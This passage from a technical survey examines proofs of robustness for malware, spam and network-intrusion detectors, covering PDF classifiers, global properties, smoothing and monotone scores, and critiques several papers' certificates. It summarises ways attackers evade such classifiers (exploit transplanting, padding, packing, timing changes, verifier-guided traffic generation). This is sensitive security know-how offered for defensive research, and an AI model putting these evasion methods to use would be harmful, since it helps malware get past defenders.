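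The developers know that one assumption on the list is false. The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape, and they state that it does not. The proof does not cover timing, for example, so a buyer who worries about timing attacks can see that the theorem won't help.

Such a list of assumptions lets a reviewer focus on a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines of code. It might not have prevented KRACK, because people can only list the assumptions they have noticed. The seL4 developers accept this, and warn that users may expect behaviour that no proved property covers. But "the device installs each key only once" would have been a short entry, and a reader might have tried to break it.

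The kernel proof also has an advantage that a local robustness certificate lacks, even with its assumptions listed. The proof's assumptions concern hardware, start-up code and privileged devices, so an ordinary program can attempt anything without breaking them. The scanner's certificate holds only if the attacker makes small changes to one particular file. A vendor who wants something closer to the kernel's guarantee needs a property that holds for every file an attacker could send.

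## What has been proved about malware and spam detectors?

Researchers have verified detectors for malicious PDFs, Windows malware, Twitter spam and web pages that secretly mine cryptocurrency. Some of the properties they proved fit real attacks much better than a small radius around one feature vector. One property covers any amount of content added to one part of a file, and others hold for every input. Detectors that satisfy these properties usually raise more false alarms.

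### Adding to a PDF and deleting from it

A PDF is a tree of objects. The branches directly under its root include the pages, the metadata and the action that runs when someone opens the file. A malicious PDF contains an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a bug in the PDF reader. Attackers disguise such files by adding content from harmless documents or deleting fields the reader doesn't need.

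Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers*, trained the first PDF malware classifier with verified robustness. It uses 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular path exists in the PDF's tree structure. An earlier detector, PDFrate, used counts such as the number of pages, which an attacker can increase without limit. With yes-or-no features, inserting content under the pages branch can switch at most 1,195 features from 0 to 1, so one box in feature space contains the results of all possible insertions there, of any size.

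Their distance between two files is the number of branches under the root in which the files differ, out of 42. Adding any number of pages counts as a distance of one, and so does deleting one metadata field. They trained the classifier on two properties:

- Insertion: if an attacker picks one branch of a malicious PDF and adds anything to it, the classifier still returns "malicious".
- Deletion: the same holds if the attacker picks one branch and deletes any part of it, or all of it.

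They also checked stronger versions, such as deletion in two branches and insertion in all 42. The boxes contain some files that no attacker would send, such as a PDF whose exploit is gone. Including these files makes the property harder to satisfy but doesn't weaken the proof.

Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its loss $L$, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. Chen and colleagues added a second term for the worst file in the box $D(x)$ around each malicious training file:

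$$L(y, f(x)) + \max_{\tilde{x} \in D(x)} L(y, f(\tilde{x})).$$

Nobody can try all $2^{1195}$ combinations of page features, so the training software replaces the maximum with an upper bound. It computes this bound by carrying linear expressions through the network, as verifiers do. A low enough bound proves that the classifier catches every file in the box. Adversarial training, the main alternative, estimates the maximum by running a known attack, so the estimate can be too low. One network trained that way withstood a bounded insertion attack on 84.6% of the test malware, but the verifier could not prove the insertion property for any file.

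The table compares three networks of the same design. The first four rows give verified robust accuracy on 3,416 malicious PDFs.

| | Ordinary training | Trained on insertion and deletion in one branch | Also trained on insertion in all branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion in one branch | 90.25% | 99.68% | 99.03% |
| Deletion in two branches | 49.82% | 85.28% | 58.58% |
| Insertion in one branch | 0% | 91.86% | 99.00% |
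| Insertion in all branches | 0% | 0% | 88.99% |
| Ordinary accuracy | 99.95% | 99.74% | 99.15% |
| False positive rate | 0.07% | 0.56% | 1.89% |

In the paper's detailed results, 99.68% is the figure for deletion in one branch and 85.28% for deletion in two, although the conclusion gives them as the results for "insertion and deletion". The insertion figure is 91.86%, which is probably too low. An attack within the same limits succeeded on only 0.03% of the files, so the true share of files that resist such attacks is between 91.86% and 99.97%.

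### What 0.56% means for a mail server

With a false positive rate of 0.56%, the verified network would quarantine 5,600 of a million harmless PDFs sent to a mail server, compared with 700 for the network with ordinary training. Suppose 1,000 malicious PDFs arrive along with the million harmless ones, and both networks catch nearly all of them. About 59% of the files in quarantine would then be malicious with the ordinary network, and about 15% with the verified one. Staff who release the verified network's quarantined files by hand would soon come to expect them to be harmless.

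The estimate is also rough, because 0.56% of the test set's 2,698 harmless PDFs is only 15 files. Even if the server's mail resembled the test set, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3,100 to 9,200 per million.

It was nevertheless a large improvement. Chen and colleagues report that earlier adversarial training had pushed false positive rates as high as 85% on PDFs and 67% on Android apps. They kept the rate down by proving a modest property. If the box around a malicious file is too big, it includes feature vectors that look like ordinary documents, and the network must classify those as malicious too. The third column of the table shows this effect, with 18,900 false alarms per million.

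### Attackers who ignore the limits

For each file with a certificate, the proof rules out evasion by an attacker who makes only the permitted changes. It doesn't cover an attacker who adds content to two branches, mixes additions with deletions, or starts from a harmless file.

Chen and colleagues tested several such attackers. The most realistic one mutates a malicious PDF at random, runs each version in a sandbox (an isolated computer) to check that it is still malicious, and keeps the versions that score as more benign. This attack eventually got all of the roughly 500 files past the verified network, though doing so took up to 475 feature changes, compared with up to 133 for the ordinary network.

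This probably would not deter attackers. The attack took three days to two weeks per network on a desktop computer, or at most about 40 minutes per file. The network trained on unlimited insertion did better and still caught 44% of the files after three weeks of an attack designed specifically against it.

Chen and colleagues found a simpler attack more effective. They moved exploits from malicious PDFs into harmless ones, which requires no knowledge of the classifier. The verified network missed all 250 of the resulting files. The network trained on unlimited insertion caught 50.8%, about as many as a monotone detector. These results do not contradict the proofs, because the proven property concerns changes to a malicious file and these files began as harmless documents. But an attacker cares only about the file that is delivered, and has no reason to start from a malicious one.

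### Properties that hold for every input

Verified robust accuracy also depends on the test set. If next month's malware differs from the test set, the share of files with certificates may be much lower. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore switched to properties that hold for all inputs in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021). They trained detectors for cryptojacking (web pages that use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency), Twitter spam accounts, and Twitter spam links.

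Because no useful classifier can keep its label under small changes everywhere, the 2021 properties restrict the score instead, or protect only confident verdicts. The detector returns "malicious" when its score $s(x)$ is at least 0. Some features are "low-cost", meaning that an attacker can change them with no real effort, such as the number of tweets an account has sent. The five properties are:

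- Monotonicity in a chosen feature: raising that feature alone never lowers the score or, for some features, never raises it.
- Stability: if $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $j$, then $|s(x) - s(x')| \le c$, however large the change in that feature.
- High confidence: if the detector is at least 98% confident that $x$ is malicious, changing low-cost features can't make it return "benign".
- Redundancy: the low-cost features form groups, and an attacker who wants to overturn a 98% verdict has to change at least one feature in every group.
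- Small neighbourhood: if no feature moves by more than $\epsilon$ standard deviations, then $|s(x) - s(x')| \le c\epsilon$.

Monotonicity can force an attacker to spend money. Chen and colleagues studied 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum and found that accounts with more followers cost more. They required that their classifier never rate an account as more suspicious because it has more followers. A spammer can still lower the score by buying an account with many followers, but has to pay more for it. Accounts with usernames of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those with longer names.

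### Training on counterexamples

The detectors in this work are sums of rules. One rule in the cryptojacking example adds $-1.99$ to the score if the page doesn't use WebAssembly (a format for fast code) and runs at most one web worker (a background task). Training goes through a loop:

1. The software adds a small decision tree to the detector to improve its accuracy, ignoring the properties.
2. A solver searches for two inputs that together violate a property. The rules contain finitely many thresholds, so the solver only has to consider which side of each threshold an input falls on. If it finds no such pair, the property holds for all inputs.
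3. If it does find a pair, the software turns the pair into a constraint on the rules. In the example, a page with one web worker scored higher than an otherwise identical page with three, which violates monotonicity. The first page got its score from a rule worth $R_1$ and the second from a rule worth $R_2$, so the constraint is $R_1 \le R_2$.
4. The software retrains the detector under all the constraints collected so far and returns to step 2. Once every property holds, it adds the next tree.

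Training fails if the constraints contradict each other, but Chen and colleagues got a working detector in all 15 cases they report. The median training time ranged from 25 minutes for cryptojacking to three days for spam links. Ordinary boosted trees, which also add up many small decision trees, took one minute.

The table gives the share of malicious items each detector caught, followed by its false positive rate, both in percent. A dash means the paper reports no such detector.

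| Proved property | Cryptojacking | Spam accounts | Spam links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary boosted trees) | 100 / 0.3 | 87.0 / 2.3 | 99.0 / 1.5 |
| Monotonicity | 100 / 0.3 | 83.2 / 3.2 | 96.3 / 3.5 |
| Stability | 100 / 0.3 | 86.0 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.3 |
| High confidence | 100 / 0.3 | 86.1 / 2.6 | 97.6 / 5.4 |
| Redundancy | – | 85.5 / 3.2 | – |
| Small neighbourhood | 100 / 0.3 | 83.9 / 2.5 | 97.1 / 2.8 |
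| All of the above that apply | 100 / 3.2 | 81.6 / 2.4 | – |

For spam accounts, proving all five properties lowers the detection rate by 5.4 percentage points and adds almost no false alarms. Chen and colleagues call the overall loss of performance modest, which is fair in this case. For cryptojacking, however, combining the properties raises the false positive rate more than tenfold. A browser that checked a million harmless pages would block 32,000 of them instead of 3,000. For spam links, the high-confidence property alone more than triples the false positive rate.

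### How much a bound on the score protects

Some of these properties protect less than their names suggest. For spam accounts, the stability constant $c$ is 8. With the usual logistic conversion from scores to probabilities, a confidence of 98% corresponds to a score of $\ln(0.98/0.02) \approx 3.9$. A detector can therefore satisfy stability even if changing a single feature lowers that score to about $-4.1$. Stability alone protects only accounts that score at least 8, which is a confidence of 99.97%, so the high-confidence property is more useful here.

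The cryptojacking detector has the opposite problem. All seven of its features are stable with $c = 0.1$, so the scores of any two pages differ by at most $7 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. Some pages must score below zero, or the detector would never return "benign". No page can therefore reach a score of 0.7, which corresponds to a confidence of about 67%. The combined detector satisfies the high-confidence property only because it never reaches the 98% confidence at which the property applies.

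For spam accounts, the high-confidence proof guarantees that if the detector flags an account with at least 98% confidence, an attacker cannot evade detection by changing only one low-cost feature. The redundancy proof extends this to several features in the same group, such as the total and daily numbers of tweets. Neither proof covers changes to two groups at once, such as when a spammer tweets more and also puts links in a smaller share of tweets. The proofs also don't help with the 18.4% of spam accounts that the combined detector misses when nobody is trying to evade it.

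### Small boxes around feature vectors

General-purpose verifiers have since made it easier to check neural networks that classify malware, but mostly for local properties. In *Case Study*, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) applied two of these verifiers, NNV and nnenum, to networks trained on two public datasets, BODMAS and Malimg. BODMAS contains 2,381 features for each of about 134,000 Windows programs. Malimg contains 9,339 malware files converted to greyscale images, with one pixel per byte.

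For BODMAS, the permitted change was a percentage of each feature's range. When all 2,381 features could change by 0.01%, the verifiers certified 94% to 100% of 100 test files, depending on the network. At 0.1%, they certified 19% to 34%. When only 39 features could change by 0.1%, they certified at least 96%. Those 39 features were counts, such as the number of imported libraries, and continuous measurements, such as entropy.

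The second result looks much better, but it applies only if the attacker leaves the other 2,342 features unchanged. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge that many of the changes in their boxes are meaningless for a real file. For example, a yes-or-no feature can't change by 0.1%. They present the study as a first step and call for research into which changes are meaningful.

Only about 43 of the 100 test files were malicious. The certificates for the rest show that small changes won't make a harmless program look malicious, which may prevent some false alarms but doesn't stop an evasion attack. The Malimg networks sort known malware into 25 families rather than separating malicious files from harmless ones, so a certificate rules out only attacks that get a file assigned to the wrong family by slightly changing its pixels. The verifiers certified between 62% and 82% of the images against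 changes of up to 3/255 per pixel.

The BODMAS networks had at most 16 hidden neurons. Verifiers have become much more capable since then, and the 2025 verification competition included a malware benchmark called Malbeware. Kaulen and colleagues list results for it in which six tools each proved the same properties in 4 to 53 seconds. *NNV3* (2026), a paper on the latest version of NNV, adds more malware benchmarks and a way to verify networks whose weights change slightly. For networks of this size, choosing a box that contains the changes attackers make is now a harder problem than getting enough computing power.

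The tool's documentation describes this less carefully than the 2024 study does. NNV's tutorial *Malware Detection* says it will "verify that adversarial evasion attacks cannot fool neural network malware classifiers", and gives appending harmless bytes as an example of such an attack. The verification covers that attack only if the padded file's features stay inside the box.

### Adding byte pairs

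*A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (Argelich, 2026) comes closer to describing something an attacker does. It provides a network whose 1,000 features record whether particular pairs of adjacent bytes occur anywhere in a program. The network has one hidden layer of 512 neurons and misclassified 302 of 7,690 test files, or about 4%, with no attack.

Appending bytes to a program can add new pairs but can't remove any. If a verifier shows that the verdict can't change, whichever absent pairs appear, the proof covers all padding, of any length. The PDF classifier gets the same advantage from its yes-or-no features.

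By default, the benchmark's script writes weaker properties than this. It picks a set number of absent pairs at random, allows them to be added, and fixes all the other features. A proof then covers only attackers who add some or all of those pairs. Real attackers can add any pairs, and can also remove pairs, for instance by compressing or encrypting the program. Users can instead supply their own list of pairs, including ones already in the file.

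The script also defines failure in an unusual way, treating the network's two outputs as probabilities and counting a change as a violation only if the wrong class gets at least 0.55. If an attacker pushed a malicious program to 52% "benign", a scanner that chooses the class with the larger output would let it through, yet the property would still count as proved. This margin may be a sensible way to avoid disputes between verifiers about rounding, but a security vendor would need to set the limit at the scanner's real threshold.

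### Voting over damaged copies

Randomized smoothing can in principle certify any detector, including the boosted trees that many malware scanners use. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, adapted it to the same kind of 2,381-feature description of Windows programs. They divide the features into groups of about 50 and make 50 copies of each file's features. In each copy, they keep a random 80% of the groups, set the rest to zero, and add Gaussian noise to 10% of the kept features. The detector classifies every copy, and the file gets the majority label.

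With two classes, the usual smoothing formula for the radius reduces to

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

where $p$ is the lower bound on the share of malicious votes, here at 99.9% confidence. In their example, 90 of 100 copies get the label "malicious", which gives $p \approx 0.78$. With noise of 0.3, the radius is $0.3 \times 0.77 \approx 0.23$.

But the proof behind this formula requires noise on every feature. Here any given feature gets noise in only about 8% of the copies, becomes zero in another 20%, and stays unchanged in the remaining 72%. The radius from the formula can therefore be too large. Suppose a detector returns "malicious" whenever one particular feature is at most 5, and a malicious file has a value of exactly 5. The detector then returns "malicious" for all the unchanged copies, all the zeroed ones and half of the noisy ones, or 96% of the copies. With 48 of 50 votes,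 the formula gives a radius of just over 0.2. But if the attacker raises the feature to 5.001, a change well within that radius, all the unchanged copies switch to "benign", and so does the majority vote.

The certificate is therefore invalid as stated. The example is artificial, but boosted trees are made of exactly this kind of sharp threshold.

Removing groups of features can support a different, valid proof. If an attacker changes only one group, every copy without that group is unchanged, so the attacker can affect only the votes of copies that keep it. When each copy keeps 20% of the groups, the attacker can change at most 20% of the votes, so a verdict with more than 70% of the votes keeps its majority. When each copy keeps 80%, as here, the attacker could change up to 80% of the votes, so even a unanimous vote would not prove robustness. Giri and colleagues list earlier methods from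 2023 that remove bytes instead of features. One certifies detectors against patches and appended content, and another against changes to one continuous stretch of a file.

The experiments don't make up for the missing proof. Giri and colleagues used the program PyMetaEngine to rewrite malware without changing what it does. The unprotected detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten files and the smoothed one caught 99.86%, so the rewriting left little to defend against. The unprotected detector got clearly worse only when they also damaged its features at random. With 40% of the feature groups damaged, it caught 84.14%, while the smoothed detector caught 99.60%. That is a real gain in reliability, but the smoothed detector had trained on the same sort of damage, and an attacker would choose changes deliberately rather than at random.

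Even a valid radius of 0.23 might be of little use to a scanner. One of the features is file size, and the paper mentions no rescaling. If that feature is measured in bytes, adding a single byte to the file changes it by more than four times the radius.

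## Does a proof about features hold for real files and network traffic?

Attackers work on files and network packets (the problem space), but verifiers work on the lists of numbers that a detector extracts from them (the feature space). A certificate for a box in feature space protects a mail server only if the box matches what attackers can do to real files. A mismatch, called the embedding gap, can mislead defenders because the box may contain vectors that no file produces, and working malware may lie far outside it.

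### Impossible vectors and missing files

In the two-feature scanner, $a$ is the number of macros divided by ten, $b$ is the file's size in megabytes, and the score is $2a - 3b + 1$. Suppose someone wants to prove that the malicious file at $(1, 0.5)$ stays in quarantine if $a$ changes by up to 0.15 and $b$ by up to 0.4. The lowest score in that box is $1.7 - 2.7 + 1 = 0$, at $(0.85, 0.9)$, so the proof fails. But no attacker can make a file at that point, because it would need 8.5 macros. The lowest-scoring real file in the box has nine macros and scores 0.1, so the scanner would quarantine every real file there.

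Features can also depend on each other. The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) points out that an Android app has to declare the permissions it uses, and that removing a declaration causes an error when the app runs. A box that lets "declares permission to send texts" and "sends texts" vary separately therefore contains broken apps.

Extra vectors like these usually make a property harder to prove, but they can also make a certificate look better than it is. Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025) found this in *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* when they tried an existing smoothing method called BARS on their own detector. Every feature in that detector lies between 0 and 1. The noise from BARS pushed most features below 0, and once the software clipped these values to the valid range, they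 did not change the detector's output. BARS therefore produced radii well above 1, larger than the whole range of real traffic.

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) tested several published attacks on Windows malware detectors. One of them, GAMMA, appends pieces of harmless programs to a malicious one, typically changing the file by 2.1 megabytes. The example attachment needs only half a megabyte of padding to get past the scanner.

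### Two conditions for a robust detector

Li and colleagues split a detector into feature extraction, which turns a file $z$ into a vector $e(z)$, and classification, which turns the vector into a label $F(e(z))$. For the whole detector to be robust, each part has to meet a condition:

- Extraction: if the attacker turns $z$ into $z'$ and the file still does the same thing, then $\|e(z) - e(z')\| \le \epsilon$.
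- Classification: if $\|e(z) - x'\| \le \epsilon$, then $F(x') = F(e(z))$.

Together, the extraction and classification conditions imply $F(e(z')) = F(e(z))$, so the attack fails. A robustness certificate establishes only the classification condition. Li and colleagues consider that condition the easier part, at least for linear classifiers, and call robust extraction the main challenge.

Their own extraction condition is a little weaker because it allows a small probability of exceptions. That makes sense for accidental changes to a file, but not for an attacker who searches for the exceptions.

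They also distinguish between small edits and large ones. A detector might extract similar features from two nearly identical files but very different features from two programs that do the same job with different code. Good features can limit the effect of some large edits. For example, renaming every variable in a macro changes many bytes but not the number of macros, and the PDF classifier's yes-or-no features limit the effect of adding any amount of content under one branch.

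Either way, the extraction condition depends on a list of the changes an attacker can make. Li and colleagues conclude that effective defences often require the defender to know this list, which partly explains why such defences are hard to design.

### Rules for network scans

Intrusion detectors classify flows, which are sequences of packets exchanged between two computers. Two attacks with the same purpose can produce flows with very different statistics, so a small box around one recorded flow poorly describes what an attacker might send. Flood and colleagues therefore wrote rules that apply to the whole input space.

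They began by choosing the detector's features. For each of the first few packets in a flow, the detector receives the size, direction, delay since the previous packet, and TCP flags (markers that open, acknowledge or close a connection). It also receives the protocol and the time since the last flow between the same two addresses. They avoided features such as average packet size, because averages depend on other features and are hard to tie to a concrete property of the traffic.

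Their simplest rule concerns nmap, a program that tries to connect to a computer's ports to find out which ones respond. Standard nmap flows are short and quick, with packets of fixed sizes. If $t$ is the time since the last flow and $q_i$ is the size of packet $i$, the rule is that for every input,

$$t \le \beta \;\text{ and }\; \alpha_i \le q_i \le \beta_i \text{ for } i = 1, 2, 3 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{malicious}.$$

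All other features can take any value. Flood and colleagues wrote the rule in Vehicle, the specification language used for the car proof, and checked it with Marabou. A network with ordinary training did not satisfy it, even after they narrowed the bounds. They then searched the region the rule describes for inputs the network misclassified and added these to the training data. The retrained network satisfied the rule and classified every test scan correctly.

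They also tested whether small neighbourhoods would have worked as well. They trained a network to detect floods of web requests and verified that it was robust within 0.1 of each data point. On flows from a different dataset, its F1 score was 0.58, compared with 0.56 for a network with ordinary training and 0.91 for one trained on global rules. (F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) Local robustness barely helped here, presumably because small random-looking changes to a flow do not resemble the ways real attacks differ.

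### How counterexamples changed the rules

Most rules failed at first. When Marabou found an input that violated a rule, a person checked whether real traffic could produce it, and if not, rewrote the rule to exclude it. For example, a rule for harmless traffic that set no lower limit on a flow's duration could fail because the neural network labels flows of negative duration as malicious. Some rules needed more than 40 counterexamples before Marabou could verify them.

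This is a sensible way to remove impossible vectors, but every exclusion shrinks the set the proof covers, so the excluded traffic must really be impossible. Flood and colleagues list impossible combinations of flags as one reason to exclude an input. But attackers can write their own packets, and nmap has a scan that sends flags no ordinary connection would use. A separate rule that labels every malformed web connection malicious reduces this risk for the flood detector.

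Flood and colleagues also left out some traffic to save computing time. Marabou has to check each alternative in a rule separately, so a rule that lets each of ten packets travel in either direction needs $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ checks. They kept only four common patterns of directions, which reduced the number of checks to 16 but covered only about 60% of the malicious training data. The proof doesn't apply to the other 40%, though the network may well classify it correctly. An attacker who knows the four patterns can try to produce a different one, for instance by sending an extra packet.

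The table shows the percentage of recorded flows that satisfy the rules. SSH attacks are attempts to guess passwords for remote logins.

| Flows | Rules | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floods of web requests | all | 99.92 | 100 |
| Floods of web requests | proved only | 65.61 | 82.83 |
| SSH attacks | all | 100 | 100 |
| SSH attacks | proved only | 40.94 | 57.44 |
| Harmless, flood experiment | all | 7.11 | 2.22 |
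| Harmless, SSH experiment | all | 10.88 | 0.12 |

Few security papers report how much real data their proofs cover, and this table makes the result much easier to judge. It also shows that the rules leave out about 98% or more of the harmless test traffic, so they provide almost no information about false alarms.

### What the traffic rules protect against

How much a rule protects depends on how much breaking its conditions would hinder the attack. A flood from one computer has to open connections quickly, so an attacker who waits long enough between them to escape the time limit is no longer flooding the target. But an attacker with thousands of computers can have each one connect only occasionally, since the detector measures the time between flows from the same address. A port scan does not need to be fast, so an attacker can spread it over a week and lose little except time.

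One of the proved rules requires the detector to label a flow harmless if the connection is well formed, packet sizes and delays are normal, and enough time has passed since the last flow. This prevents some false alarms, but it also guarantees that the detector will miss every attack with those features, such as a single malicious request to a web server. That may be acceptable in a detector for floods, but an operator would need another tool for other attacks.

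The rules can contain mistakes. In both the paper and a later doctoral thesis, Flood (2025), *Enhancing Trust in NIDS*, the rule for Hulk, a tool that floods web servers, ends in "benign" where the surrounding text clearly implies "malicious". The mistake is probably in the text rather than the code. But if it were in the code, a verifier could still prove that a classifier satisfies the wrong rule.

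According to Flood and colleagues, training on the rules lowered accuracy on the training data from above 0.99 to between 0.88 and 0.96, although the original figure was probably a result of overfitting. Verifying all the global rules took about eight minutes on the main network, which had about 44,000 parameters, but verifying a single rule on a network with 2.8 million parameters took five and a half hours. They acknowledge these limits on size and the human effort involved, and say that no specification of malicious traffic can be complete.

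### Turning counterexamples into traffic

A verifier can also help an attacker evade a detector or a defender test one. Flood and colleagues took a network trained to detect SQL injection, an attack that inserts malicious commands into database queries, and searched for changes that would make it miss an attack. The search could alter only packets sent by the attacker, by delaying them, padding them or switching on unimportant flags. Delays worked best, padding needed much larger changes, and flags alone never worked.

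They treated the results as traffic an attacker could send, but the results were still feature vectors. Turning a vector back into a file or a flow is difficult. Li and colleagues note that researchers often ignore the dependencies between features when they do this, so the rebuilt file has different features from the ones they wanted.

A companion paper addresses this problem for network traffic: Flood, Casadio and colleagues (2025), *Generating traffic-level adversarial examples from feature-level specifications*. It uses a program called PackGen, which summarises recorded traffic as a Markov chain, a model of how likely each kind of packet is to follow another. The process, which Flood describes in more detail, has four steps:

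1. PackGen summarises the packets of a recorded attack.
2. The verifier looks for a feature vector that the detector misclassifies, within limits such as "the attacker can change only the timing".
3. Software adjusts PackGen's summary to match that vector.
4. PackGen generates a new file of packets, which the tester runs through the whole detector, including feature extraction.

The last step checks whether the evasion still works once the altered features are converted back into real traffic. Flood and colleagues report that their method outperformed projected gradient descent, a standard attack that repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most increases the neural network's error.

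Generating packet files closes the embedding gap for attacks but not for proofs. A single file that evades the detector shows a weakness. A security proof requires every packet file the attacker could send to fall inside the proved region, and no number of generated examples can establish that.

### Scores that can only rise

A defender can limit the direction in which an attacker can change a file, rather than the size of the change. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) start with a list of transformations that the attacker can apply to a program, and call a detector robust if no sequence of them turns a "malicious" verdict into "benign".

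Their theorem has two conditions. No transformation on the list may lower any feature, and the score must never fall when features rise. If the attacker turns program $P$ into $P'$, then every feature of $P'$ is at least as large as in $P$, so

$$s(e(P')) \ge s(e(P)) \ge \tau,$$

and the verdict stays "malicious". This is monotonicity, as in the spam detectors, but with an explicit condition on feature extraction. It needs no radius, so the attacker can add any amount of content. Impossible vectors don't matter much either, because the proof never has to search a box.

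The two-feature scanner fails the test because its score falls by 3 for every megabyte of padding. Suppose the vendor replaces the score with $2a - 1$ and keeps the threshold at 0, so that the scanner quarantines every file with more than five macros. Padding then has no effect on the score, and adding macros only raises it. But a harmless two-megabyte spreadsheet with eight macros used to score $-3.4$ and now scores 0.6, so the scanner quarantines it. A monotone detector can't lower a file's score for containing something an attacker could add.

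Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features of Windows programs that they expected to be hard to lower, such as the numbers of sections and imported functions. They compared these with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, some of which attackers can easily lower. For example, adding text to a program reduces the share of each character that the text doesn't contain.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing gives 50%. "Withstood" is the share of 200 malware samples that the detector still caught under every one of eight known attacks, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack.

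| Model | AUC, 40 features | Withstood | AUC, EMBER | Withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 89.9% | 100% | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Boosted trees | 92.3% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotone boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% | 96.2% | 81.0% |

Making the boosted trees monotone, as the proof requires, lowers the AUC from 92.3% to 76.2% with the 40 features, so a harmless file outscores a malicious one almost a quarter of the time. A mail server could hardly use such a detector on its own. The EMBER columns also show that a monotone score doesn't help if attackers can lower the features. Both monotone models there withstood slightly fewer attacks than the ordinary versions.

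Most of the practical benefit came from the choice of features. Ordinary models with the 40 features withstood nearly every attack and detected malware much better. Gimenez and colleagues prefer the random forest, but it has no proof of robustness, and a new attack might do better than the eight they tried.

They also selected features automatically, keeping only the EMBER features that never decreased in 1,033 examples of attacks. With these features, monotone boosted trees reached an AUC of 86.7% and withstood every attack. This seems a better compromise, but the theorem applies only if new attacks don't lower any of the selected features, which the examples can't guarantee.

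The paper also states a converse, that one can rewrite any robust detector as a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. As printed, the result holds for any detector, robust or not, because the transformed feature can be the detector's own score. The useful version would add the condition that attackers can only raise the new feature. A robust detector meets this condition if the new feature is its verdict, but this doesn't help anyone find good features.

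### Counting edited bytes

Another fix is to avoid hand-made features. Huang and colleagues certify MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, against a limited number of edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one byte. The edit distance between two files is the smallest number of edits that turns one into the other. The classifier's input is the file itself, so the extraction condition holds automatically.

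The method is a form of randomized smoothing. The operator makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy with probability $p$, and takes a vote. Suppose an attacker edits $r$ bytes. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove every trace of the edits, and the copy could equally well have come from the original file. The attack can therefore lower the share of "malicious" votes by at most $1 - p^r$. If the original share was $\mu$, the verdict survives as long as $\mu - (1 - p^r) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives a certified radius of

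$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\ln(3/2 - \mu)}{\ln p} \right\rfloor.$$

With $p = 0.995$, a unanimous vote gives a radius of 138 bytes, and a 90% vote gives 101.

On one dataset, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 96.5% when the detector read just one byte in 200. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, and 91% of test files were both correctly classified and certified at 128 bytes. Deleting 99.9% of the bytes raised the median radius to 688 bytes but lowered accuracy to 83.7%. The tradeoff was worse on a second dataset, where accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% and the median radius was only 68 bytes. The certificates are statistical, and each has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

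Defenders can get larger radii for malware by requiring fewer "malicious" votes to flag a file. If the scanner quarantines every file when at least 5% of its copies are voted "malicious", the median radius rises to 578 bytes for malicious files and falls to 10 for harmless ones. Huang and colleagues kept the error rates about the same by adjusting the underlying network. This suits a mail scanner, since attackers rarely want to get harmless files quarantined.

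The table shows how many bytes five published attacks typically change and how often they succeeded on the first dataset. In these tests the smoothed detector deleted 97% of the bytes, which limits the radius to 22.

| Attack | What it changes | Median edit distance | Success, unprotected | Success, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HField | header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% |
| HDOS | an obsolete part of the header | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% |
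| Disp | moves code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% |
| Slack | unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% |
| GAMMA | appends harmless content | 2.1 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% |

A radius of 137 bytes covers typical edits by HField and HDOS, which rarely worked even without protection. The attacks that did work change about 125 to 15,000 times as many bytes. Huang and colleagues call certifying robustness against these attacks an open challenge.

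A radius of this size still has some value. Huang and colleagues ran a published set of YARA rules, which many companies use to recognise malware, and found that 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes each. An attacker could probably evade most of those rules with an edit that the certificate covers.

But bytes are a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Appending two megabytes of junk takes one command, and a monotone detector could be unaffected by it. Huang and colleagues also counted edits to machine instructions, which often contain several bytes each, and got a median radius of 137 instructions. This certificate covers more realistic changes, but it relies on another program to find the instructions, so the guarantee again depends on feature extraction, which the attacker can try to confuse.

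### When the attacker encrypts the whole program

Malware authors often use a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small piece of code that unpacks it at run time. The packed file does the same damage, but nearly all of its bytes are different.

The edit-distance certificate gives no protection against this. Certifying $r$ edits with a simple majority requires each copy of an $n$-byte file to keep at most about $0.69\,n/r$ bytes on average. If the attacker can replace the entire file, $r$ is about as large as $n$, so the average copy would contain less than one byte. A better classifier could not fix this, because the copies would contain almost nothing to classify.

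A monotone detector's guarantee has no limit on the size of a change, but it assumes that attackers can only increase the features, and packing can decrease them. Packed programs typically import only a few functions until they unpack themselves, so features that count imported functions fall. Gimenez and colleagues assume that the attacker lacks the malware's source code. This is plausible for criminals who rent their malware but not for the people who write it, and packers don't need the source code anyway. The paper mentions that packing can hide content from this kind of detector but reports no test against packing. In the simplified scanner, an attacker who packs the work of ten macros into one encrypted macro lowers the score from 1 to $-0.8$, and the scanner delivers the file.

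Encryption affects the intrusion detector less because its features are sizes, times and flags rather than content. The detector's weakness is that attackers can change the timing.

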